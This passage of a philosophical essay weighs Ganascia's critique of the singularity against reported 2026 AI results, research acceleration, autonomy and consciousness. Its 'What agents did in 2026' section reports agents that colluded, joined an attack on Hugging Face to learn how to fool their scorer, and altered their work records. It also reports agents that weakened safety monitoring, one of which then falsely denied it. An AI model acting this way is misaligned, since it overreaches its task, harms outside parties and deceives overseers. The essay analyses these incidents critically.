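These examples might not persuade a sceptic, because skill at a game is a modest kind of knowledge. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described AI results that were good enough for professional journals, but none that was a "world-beating breakthrough" on its own.

That changed within weeks, when OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Human mathematicians soon improved on it substantially, so people could still take a machine's idea further than the machine had.

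On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, put the number at 372. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed more than twenty years earlier. A unique game consists of variables, each of which can take one of k values, and rules that link pairs of variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that for every small positive number ε, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some choice satisfies nearly all the rules (at least a share 1 − ε) from games in which no choice satisfies more than a share ε. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions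 a computer can check quickly.

Suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the machine's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this field rewrites a value as a much longer string, so that checking a few places can expose errors. Moshkovitz recognized neither the long code nor the short code, the constructions she would have expected. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Her failure to recognize the proof's central device counts against the view that machines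 only rearrange what people have given them, because she was the expert best placed to recognize it.

Later that month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. Earlier methods had reduced the exponent to a smaller fixed fraction of n, and the hypothesis held that every algorithm's exponent must be at least some fixed fraction of n. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any such fraction. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar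 result.

Many researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis in their work. The model can't have got the algorithm by repeating what experts knew, because they worked on the assumption that no such algorithm existed.

Several more famous problems fell in November:

- A conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson himself had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. In 2019 he had blogged about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong, as Aaronson recalled in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).
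- The generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions closely tied to the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge obtained the proof from Anthropic's models, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day, with slightly different bounds, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

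Machines also make mistakes in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the 3-SAT result are safer because Lean has checked every step.

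A defender of the original claim might reply that the models learned their mathematics from human texts, but so did every human mathematician. Leroux and Larivée could also argue that knowledge requires understanding, which the machine may lack. They cite the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. On 7 October, Aaronson thought that hardly any of OpenAI's new proofs had a human who understood them either. Whether knowledge requires understanding is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't limit what machines can find out, which is all the loop requires.

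Machines do produce new results, and this is settled in mathematics and computer science. Other sciences are a harder test because chemists and biologists have to check ideas with experiments instead of Lean. AI research lies in between, since some of its ideas come with proofs but most have to be tested with a training run.

### A program that rewrites itself

The interviewer in 2024 also suggested to Ganascia that a machine could reprogram itself. He answered that this is the definition of machine learning and is not new, since a learning machine rewrites its own program from observations and experiments. For him, the real question was whether the machine has a will.

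Ganascia is right that self-modification is old, but his answer covers only one kind of it. During training, a procedure that people wrote adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, example after example, while the procedure and the network's layout stay the same. A chess program that improves with practice is learning in this way. Good's loop consists of research, such as a program inventing a better way for chess programs to learn. Such research doesn't obviously require a will, since a company that wants a better model can supply the goal.

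### How much AI research does AI do?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day its research staff worked. Such figures measure activity, and OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with them. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

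In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimating how often agents finish a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI notes OpenAI's caveat that researchers were delegating a different mix of tasks by October. Some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

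Success rates also varied widely around the average. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. By Amdahl's law, the overall pace depends more on the work that agents do badly.

Who has the ideas matters even more. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the closest thing in the evidence to Good's second step, because a machine contributed to the method that produced a better machine. The same researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop",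 but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It estimated this share at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. Anthropic's chart still put the highest level of automation at zero. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to the excited reactions to the chart. He argued that delegating tasks is several steps away from automating a whole process, and further still from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He pointed to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether their users are better off,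 and they still need their engineers. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep doing the work between tasks, which limits the pace.

Narayanan's objection is strong against figures that count hours or lines of code, but weaker against studies of the end results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes one such study, in which a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it.

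The estimate is fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

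People who accept the estimate still disagree about what follows from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the current name for Good's loop, less than a year away. Linch argues that a doubling understates the effect because AI speeds up only the research work and not the supply of chips, so the research work must have become far more than twice as fast. But if research work is that much faster and models improve only twice as fast, limits on chips and experiments are already slowing the loop.

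A single doubling could be the start of a self-improvement loop or a one-off gain from giving researchers a much better tool. The evidence for a loop would be stronger if the pace kept rising while people contributed less and less, and if more computing couldn't explain the rise. There are signs that Anthropic is getting closer to such a loop. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, although they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

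Ganascia's remark about machine learning therefore doesn't refute Good's argument, but the evidence doesn't yet confirm that argument either. AI is speeding up AI research, probably by a lot. No company has shown a self-improvement loop that accelerates without people, and at OpenAI people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

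## Can a machine that only computes act on aims of its own?

Ganascia asked whether self-modifying machines have a will. He had explained why this matters in a 2018 article for a French defence journal. He argued that engineers and philosophers mean such different things by "autonomy" that a machine can have plenty of one kind and none of the other. His confidence that machines won't turn against people is based on this distinction.

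### The car that refuses to go to the swimming pool

Ganascia (2018), in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, traces the word "autonomy" to the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. Something is autonomous if it makes its own laws. The term was first used for cities and states. Enlightenment philosophers then applied it to individuals who stop deferring to religion and tradition and decide for themselves which rules to live by. The opposite is heteronomy, obedience to laws from outside. Ganascia counts hunger, pain and anger among these outside laws, because they can make people act against their own resolutions. He calls autonomy of this kind an ideal that nobody fully reaches.

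A car with such autonomy would go wherever it decided. Its owner might ask to go to the swimming pool, and the car might refuse because parking there is awkward or because it would rather do something else. A weapon would pick targets by its own criteria and ignore its orders. Ganascia thinks such machines would be useless, because their owners couldn't predict what they would do and so couldn't use them for any purpose.

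In the "autonomous" cars that engineers build, the passenger sets the destination, and the car uses information from its sensors to work out how to steer, brake and accelerate to get there. Ganascia calls this automatism, meaning that a chain of material causes runs from the information to the action without a person intervening. A weapon that is automatic in this sense attacks whatever matches the radar signature its operators have chosen.

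He treats the word "agent" in the same way. In computing, an agent is anything that has sensors, a set of possible actions, a procedure for choosing between them, and either goals or a reward function, which is a rule for scoring results. It chooses its actions but not its goals. Ganascia adds that it isn't an agent in the philosophical sense, because a philosopher's agent originates its actions, while the machine only executes instructions that people wrote. He therefore considers an "autonomous agent" neither autonomous nor an agent, and compares it to the knife in a joke by the eighteenth-century writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, which has no blade and no handle.

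The argument about goals is better than the one about origins. If material causes prevent a machine from originating its actions, they may prevent people from doing so too, since neurons are material causes. Ganascia also says that the causes inside an artificial agent are perfectly identified. That is true of a thermostat but not of a large neural network, because training sets billions of values in the network that nobody chose by hand. Andler and Khamassi (2025) note in *IA, quo vadis ?* that even the builders of language models can't fully explain how the models answer so aptly.

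The claim that unpredictable machines are useless is also doubtful. In the first sentence of his own article, Ganascia says that engineers call a machine autonomous when its behaviour is unpredictable and effective. Owners evidently accept unpredictability if the results are good enough.

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree rather than dividing systems into two kinds. He takes three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far a system's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far that behaviour arises from within the system instead of from an outside design, and how far the system can examine and change its own workings. A system might score high on one and low on another. Wheeler thinks that a rebellious superintelligence would also need the ability to form a plan for its own life and revise it as it learns. On this view, Ganascia's two cars are far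 apart on the same scale, and real machines can move along it.

### Weapons that select their targets

Ganascia applies his distinction to "killer robots". In 2015 and 2017, AI researchers signed open letters asking for limits on autonomous weapons, which they compared to gunpowder and the atomic bomb. By the usual definition, these weapons select their targets and fire without human intervention. Ganascia thinks the whole confusion comes from the verb "select".

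A weapon that selects its own targets could be one that sorts what it detects by a criterion people fixed in advance. Ganascia argues that this is nothing new, because a landmine already selects its target and goes off without anyone's intervention. Guns on the border between the two Koreas reportedly give a warning and then fire when they detect movement, and both devices use little or no AI. Alternatively, the weapon could decide for itself what counts as a target. That would be a revolution, but nobody knows how to build such a weapon or even what it would be like. He concludes that there is little reason to fear a new generation of weapons that would transform war.

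This is a fair objection to the comparison with gunpowder, but whether a technology is new is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A landmine has no goals or will, yet it kills whoever steps on it. Most states have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and they didn't need to believe that mines have a will of their own to do so.

The first meaning of "select" also raises a difficulty, because engineers who train a network choose its examples but not the exact boundary it draws between a target and everything else. Wheeler describes an experiment on a network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. The researchers changed the car pictures too slightly for people to notice, and the network no longer classified them as cars. Similarly, an officer might tell a weapon to attack tanks, and the weapon might apply a criterion that neither the officer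 nor its makers chose. The weapon would still have no will, but its operators would not have fixed its criterion in advance in the way Ganascia's account assumes.

### Pascal's calculator and Dennett's chess computer

In the 2024 interview, Ganascia made the same distinction by referring to Blaise Pascal, who built a geared machine in the 1640s that could add and subtract. In the remark he was referring to, which Visionary Marketing prints, Pascal wrote in his *Pensées* that the machine's effects come nearer to thought than anything animals do, but that it does nothing that would let us attribute a will to it, as we do to animals. Ganascia said that computers, too, produce effects closer to thought than those of any animal, including human beings, yet nothing suggests that they have a will.

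The remark explains why he has little fear of machines he praises so highly. He sees thought and will as separate, so machines can become better at thinking without gaining a will.

Pascal's reason, however, concerns what the machine does. We attribute a will to a dog because it goes round a fence to reach its food and tries another way when the gate is shut. The calculator never did anything like this. If behavior is the test, Pascal's verdict on his calculator can't settle the question for every later computer, because later machines may behave differently.

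Ganascia then turns to Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who introduced the term "intentional system". People say that Siri is mistaken, or that a robot vacuum cleaner went into a corner because it knew there was dust there. Ganascia sees nothing wrong with this way of talking, but he regards it as a projection onto inanimate things.

Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. One of his main examples, from 1971, was a chess-playing computer. Its opponent can't follow what happens in the circuits, but can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett thought that if such predictions work reliably across many situations, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs. One can reject this philosophy and still use the method, and a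 player who refuses to think of the computer as trying to win will play worse against it.

### Three senses of consciousness

Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that consciousness is the crux of the problem and distinguished three meanings of the word. The first is the projection he found in Dennett.

The second is reflection, which means looking back at an action and asking whether it was right. Ganascia thinks machines can do a version of this. A learning machine reviews its past choices and no longer hesitates where it once did. His team also works on programs that examine the consequences of possible actions before acting, then choose the one that best fits the rules they were given.

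The third is emotion, which he thinks is probably the most important. A machine with feelings would want pleasant ones, and it might refuse when someone asked it for something else. Ganascia reuses the car example from his 2018 article with a new destination. The passenger asks to go to the beach, but the car answers that there is too much sand and drives to a cinema with a very clean car park. Ganascia says that such a machine would be a disaster and that fortunately it doesn't exist.

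But the car doesn't need feelings to behave like this. Suppose the manufacturer wants to save on cleaning and adds a penalty for sand to the program that plans the route. If the penalty is large enough and the program is allowed to change the destination, the car will drive to the cinema, and the passenger will miss the beach just as if the car had feelings. Feelings don't guarantee disobedience either, since a well-trained sheepdog has them and still obeys.

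As an example of confusion about consciousness, Ganascia mentioned an 88-page article that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had co-signed "last August". According to Ganascia, it explained that today's machines show signs of consciousness and suggested that they would soon be conscious. He evidently meant *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, August 2023), which Bengio signed with eighteen others.

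Butlin and colleagues wrote that their analysis suggests that "no current AI systems are conscious". This is the report's main finding, and it is nearly the opposite of what Ganascia described. They also found no obvious technical barriers to building systems that would meet their criteria. Ganascia probably remembered this as a forecast, but it is a much weaker claim. A machine could meet all the criteria and still not be conscious if the theories behind them are wrong.

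Simon and Long (2023), who co-wrote the report, explain in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* how they reached this result. They assumed that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, a view called computational functionalism. They then took five scientific theories of consciousness and listed what each requires of a conscious system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a later paper that builds on the method, counts 14 of these indicators. The more indicators a system has, the more confident one should be that it is conscious.

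One of the five, global workspace theory, holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space in the brain that broadcasts it to many specialized parts, or modules. A language model has something that looks like a shared space, a running record that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Simon and Long explain that it fails the test because an indicator is missing wherever the modules are located. If each module sits in particular layers, the record doesn't broadcast to all of them, because information only moves forward through the network. If the modules are spread across the layers, nothing separates them from the record itself.

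Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here's How We Can Tell* (2023) reported that models like ChatGPT arguably have some of the indicators tied to this theory, but that no existing system is a strong candidate. Someone recalling this in conversation could easily turn "some indicators" into "signs of consciousness". Members of the research team were blunter in The Conversation's *Why ChatGPT isn't conscious but future AI systems might be*, writing that no current system comes close to meeting the standard.

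The report therefore supported Ganascia more than he realized, at least about the machines of 2023. His disagreement with Butlin and colleagues is about future machines. They hold that evidence can bear on whether a machine is conscious, and that the answer may depend on the machine's design.

Their question also differs from his, because they asked whether there is something it is like to be the system, not whether it would obey. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use the example of a bacterium to separate acting towards a goal from being aware. It swims towards nutrients and away from poisons, presumably without any awareness. If they are right, consciousness is not central to what worries people about AI.

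### From "no will" to "no danger"

Ganascia's argument, put together from the article and the interview, runs as follows.

1. A machine will turn against people only if it has a will of its own that opposes theirs.
2. To have a will of one's own is to set one's own ends.
3. A machine that computes pursues only the ends that people give it.
4. So it has no will of its own, and it won't turn against people.

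The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is a definition that anyone can grant for the sake of argument, and the main objection is to the first.

"Turn against" can mean betrayal, as when a servant comes to hate a master. In that sense the first premise is true, but the conclusion is then only that machines won't betray us. The phrase can also mean that a machine acts against people's interests and is hard to stop. This second sense is the one that matters for safety, and it makes the premise false, because a machine only has to pursue some goal effectively while people are in the way.

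A chess program shows this in a harmless form. It looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will make the best replies, and plays the move that leads to the highest score. It will beat a player who badly wants to win, although it wants nothing itself. More generally, an agent of this kind has a set A of possible actions and a score U for outcomes, and it picks

the action a in A for which the expected value of U, given a, is highest.

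The rule contains no term for who chose U, and none for whether anything feels good when U goes up. If two machines have the same U, the same options and the same information, they will act alike, even if a person wrote one score and the other arose by accident. The chess program is safe because A contains only legal chess moves. A program that can also send messages, spend money or run commands on other computers has a much larger A, and some of the actions in it may hurt people. (Arguments about badly stated goals, and about intermediate goals such as resources that would serve almost any final goal, start from this point.)

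In the interview, Ganascia asked whether the machine has a will that would contradict ours. He restated this as whether it could stop for no reason, or take you somewhere you hadn't imagined and that doesn't match the objective. He didn't think we need to worry about that. But a machine can take you somewhere you hadn't imagined and still match the objective, because going there may be the most effective way to reach it.

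A machine also does not need to be clever to cause harm. Wheeler describes how a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car detected her about six seconds before the impact. She was pushing a bicycle, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the engineers had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic stops. The car was autonomous only in the technical sense, and its only goal was to complete the trip it had been set.

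Andler and Khamassi make the same point about AI in general. They are sceptical of stories about machines that subjugate humanity, and they find it hard to say what it would mean for a machine to become fully autonomous. But they write that AI is already dangerous without a high degree of autonomy or general intelligence. They cite military robots with very limited abilities that have wounded or killed people by mistake over the past twenty years.

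None of these accidents threatened humanity, and Ganascia could reply that only a will could turn an accident into a catastrophe. He would need to argue for that separately, because the damage a machine does depends on its capabilities and what it has access to, and he concedes that machines already outdo us in many capacities.

### Who answers for the machine?

Ganascia's better reply is about responsibility. In the Tempe crash, people wrote the software, disabled the brakes and decided to test the car on public roads. A newspaper that reports that the car decided not to brake leaves these people out. Wheeler agrees that nobody can blame the car. He says one might instead blame the company that owns it, its designers and engineers, or the safety driver, but he doesn't think one rule can settle every case.

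This is a strong reason to be careful with words. A company that says its AI "went rogue" may be describing its own negligence. The point also fits Ganascia's demand in the interview that machines always remain subject to our will and control, which is a demand on the people who make them.

But it doesn't support the first premise, because knowing who is responsible for a harm doesn't tell us how likely the harm is. A dangerous dog can still bite even though its owner is responsible for the bites. The people responsible for a machine also need to know what it is likely to do, and if the machine is complicated, the most useful description may be that it is trying to get something. An engineer who says "this program will look for any way to raise its score" is giving the company a reason to act, not making excuses for it.

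Ganascia's demand for control is also hard to reconcile with his argument. If machines could never escape our control, we would not need to insist on keeping it. He presumably means that engineers should not build the disobedient car, and most people who worry about AI would agree with him.

### How much of the goal do people supply?

The third premise, that machines pursue only the ends people give them, is partly true, to a degree that depends on how much an instruction leaves open. Andler and Khamassi distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy. An "autonomous" submarine that fetches an object from a wreck has only derived autonomy, because it works out its own path and movements but an operator chose the mission. This fits Ganascia's view. They also describe an intermediate case, in which some robots now choose their own sub-goals and people set only the final one. A robot whose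 final goal is to become unbeatable at chess may decide to recharge its battery first, then practise handling the pieces, and then work out how many chess books are worth reading before it plays.

Researchers give robots this freedom because they often don't know the solution themselves. Andler and Khamassi give the example of a maze whose exit lies to the north but can only be reached by first going a long way south. The researchers test many robots, keep the best ones and make small random changes to their programs for the next round. If the score measures closeness to the exit, the robots that go south score poorly and are discarded, so no robot ever reaches the exit. If the researchers add a bonus for trying new paths, some of the robots that go south are kept, and their successors reach the exit.

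The two authors conclude that artificial general intelligence requires some autonomy, meaning the capacity to set one's own goals and actions and put them in order. Without much of this capacity, a machine might solve the problems people give it, but it couldn't identify new problems worth solving. They also argue that AI must learn from physical action, as robots do, to become general. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this second claim somewhat, since they came from language models without bodies, but they don't affect the point about goals.

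This is a difficulty for Ganascia, who counts scientific discovery among the functions that AI is meant to reproduce. If discovery involves deciding what to investigate, a machine that reproduces it must make such decisions. He can answer that these are still sub-goals serving an end that people chose. That answer is convincing when the end is the swimming pool, but less so when it is "improve our next model" or "learn something new", because these instructions specify very little and leave the machine to determine nearly everything that happens.

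Formosa and colleagues defend something like Ganascia's position in more detail. They place autonomy on a spectrum, from a computer that follows a complex algorithm without human input at each moment, like a self-driving car, up to a mature human being. Such a person generates and revises goals, has a reasonable range of options, and can reflect critically on the values behind the choice. The requirement for a range of options comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a man stuck in a pit who makes choices but doesn't direct his life, because he can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

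Formosa and colleagues place current systems near the bottom because training imposes values from outside that the systems can't revise. They even deny that AI has the basic agency of a bacterium, arguing that it stays within preset objectives and can't adapt to new circumstances. That second claim is now outdated, since by 2026 agents were working for days and changing their plans when they met obstacles. The claim about values is harder to refute, because nobody has shown that an AI system can examine its values and endorse them the way a thoughtful adult can.

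But a machine can be dangerous without this kind of autonomy. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI to people who have grown up under oppression and absorbed values that aren't really their own. The comparison is apt, and it should worry anyone who takes comfort from AI's lack of autonomy, because a soldier whom a regime has indoctrinated since childhood can still shoot people even though he may not be autonomous.

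### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a piece of software with a known flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

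The agents soon worked out a general way to produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. (METR understands that OpenAI had never put such a check in place.) Most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some also tried to alter the records of their own work, with small successes. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up and passed on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator.

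In Ganascia's terms, this is technical autonomy, and the agents have far more of it than his car does. They chose sub-goals, divided the work and kept at it for days without a person directing the steps. They also meet the conduct test in Pascal's remark rather well, since they got around one barrier after another.

The evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), one of the AI agents they used had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't believe that it deceived them but can't confirm this. The account of motives depends partly on such points of interpretation, though the basic facts don't.

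It is harder to say whether the agents had aims of their own. Ganascia could point out that they were all trying to pass a test that people had set them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they were trying to trick the scorer. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, because the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do that.

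This explanation covers most of what happened, but one observation fits it badly. Cotra, another of the investigators, reports that agents often helped the group when doing so didn't benefit their own task. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail that task, and several of these volunteers ended their runs early. If each agent pursued only its assigned goal of passing its own test, it had no reason to do this. Part of the explanation may be that some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. Or the models may have picked up habits of teamwork in training. In either case, nobody at OpenAI gave them the goal of helping the group, so "the ends that people give it" is too simple a description of what such a machine pursues.

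It doesn't follow that the agents had a will in Ganascia's sense, because a habit from training is also a law from outside. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to find out what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them. This approach is sensible because investigators can study where a machine's aims come from without first deciding whether they count as aims.

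Talk of motives is already useful for prediction. Cotra told Axios that companies can strengthen their test environments, but that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for holes if they have the same motivations. She can predict this without claiming that an agent feels or wills anything, as Dennett could when he predicted the chess computer's moves.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported under the headline *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents had pushed too hard at their ordinary work, but it had no satisfying explanation.

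If the benign explanation is correct, Ganascia is right that there was no rebellion. But the monitoring was still weaker, by as much as it would have been if the agents had hated their makers. Motive would affect what happens next, because an agent that is merely over-persistent might stop once its instructions are clearer, while one that wanted to escape oversight would look for another way. The two cases have no satisfying explanation, so we can't tell from them which kind of agent was involved.

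Ganascia follows Rousseau and Kant in holding that people are free when they knowingly adopt rules and keep to them, and are slaves to their desires when they do whatever they please at each moment. His account suggests that the agents of July lacked this kind of freedom. METR found agents that recognized the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined it anyway, like someone who knows a rule but gives in to temptation. A machine that could keep to a rule it had adopted would have more philosophical autonomy than they did. It might well be safer too, though it could also adopt a bad rule.

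## Is the singularity a religious story presented as science?

If past doublings can't justify the forecast and machines have no will of their own, it is odd that so many intelligent people expect the singularity. Ganascia argues that they are repeating an old story, which he calls a myth, in the vocabulary of computing.

In everyday speech, a myth is a false belief that many people share. Scholars of religion use the word for a story, true or not, about where a community came from and where it is going. Ganascia's title draws on both meanings, since he thinks the forecast lacks evidence and repeats an old kind of tale. The French sociologist Liogier (2017), in *Convergence(s) et singularité(s)*, keeps to the scholarly meaning. He calls transhumanist mythology "not a simple fiction but a plausible framework for interpreting reality", which leaves open whether its predictions will come true.

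Ganascia has also told the story as fiction, in a novel he published under the name Gabriel Naëj. Its title means "this morning, Mum was uploaded". He told Visionary Marketing that it is about a mother who decides to live on after her death as a robot with her downloaded consciousness. She disconcerts her son by choosing the most beautiful body she can get, which is a sex robot's.

### How far the comparison with religion fits

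The publisher's summary of Ganascia's book uses the phrase "new millenarianism". Millenarianism is the belief that a total transformation of the world is close, and the term comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The phrase is Seuil's, not Ganascia's, but the summary as a whole suggests four features to look for in each author: a break in time, an elect who understand it, release from the body, and a final salvation or doom.

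Vinge's account best fits the idea of a break in time. He wrote that the change would throw away all the human rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". But in comments he later added to the essay, he allowed for a slower change, distinguishing a hard takeoff, which would take a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. Kurzweil's account fits less well, because his curve is smooth and he thinks the rupture exists only for people who have not enhanced themselves. Neither expects anyone to intervene from outside history, as God does in Revelation. Vinge thought that human competitiveness would cause the singularity, and that people could still influence the conditions in which it began.

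The elect are easiest to find in Kurzweil's first book on the subject, where he calls someone a "singularitarian" if they understand the singularity and have thought about what it means for their own life. This sounds a little like conversion. Vinge has no such group. He expected the idea to become commonplace, and he thought the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were only tweaking some parameters. In his account, understanding the singularity wouldn't protect anyone from it. Leroux and Larivée describe a different elect, the rich, who would get the new biotechnology first and could use it to abuse everyone else. Their worry is about inequality and doesn't depend on a comparison with religion.

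Kurzweil and Moravec both hope to move minds into machines, and so offer release from the body. Good's argument doesn't include this. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that AGI has nothing to do with downloading human consciousness, so he can't use the promise of escaping the body against people who forecast only AGI.

Leroux and Larivée argue that uploading assumes dualism, the view that mind and body are separate, and they find this surprising at a time when neuroscientists explain thought by studying the brain. But Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern isn't traditional dualism. A song can be copied from a record to a computer file without having a soul, and it always needs some physical medium. The harder question for Kurzweil is whether the copy would be the same person, which even someone who believes that minds are physical could deny.

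The literature contains both salvation and doom, but usually in different authors. Kurzweil promises salvation. Vinge thought the world after the singularity could be "pretty bad", and that the physical extinction of humanity was one possibility, perhaps not the most frightening. Good leaves the outcome open with his proviso that the machine be docile. In the religious versions, a judge usually sorts people by how they have lived, but neither Vinge nor Good describes anything like this. Vinge comes closest when he recalls a rule he attributes to Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admits that most of his friends don't believe in it, and that it is hard to say what a superior machine would gain by following it.

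So the religious comparison fits Kurzweil well, Vinge in part and Good hardly at all. This matters because Good's argument, unlike the other two, doesn't depend on trend lines.

### Is it a form of gnosis?

Critics of transhumanism often compare it with gnosis, the teaching of certain religious groups in the first centuries AD. In the philosopher Hans Jonas's account, gnostics believed that an ignorant lower power had made the material world, that a divine spark was trapped in the human body, and that secret knowledge of its origin would free it. ("Gnosis" is Greek for knowledge.)

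Seuil's summary of Ganascia's book and Ben-Ari's review refer to millenarianism and the monotheistic religions but don't mention gnosis, so neither is evidence that Ganascia makes the comparison with gnosis. The two comparisons differ because Jews, Christians and Muslims generally believe that God made the world good and will put it right, whereas gnostics want to escape it.

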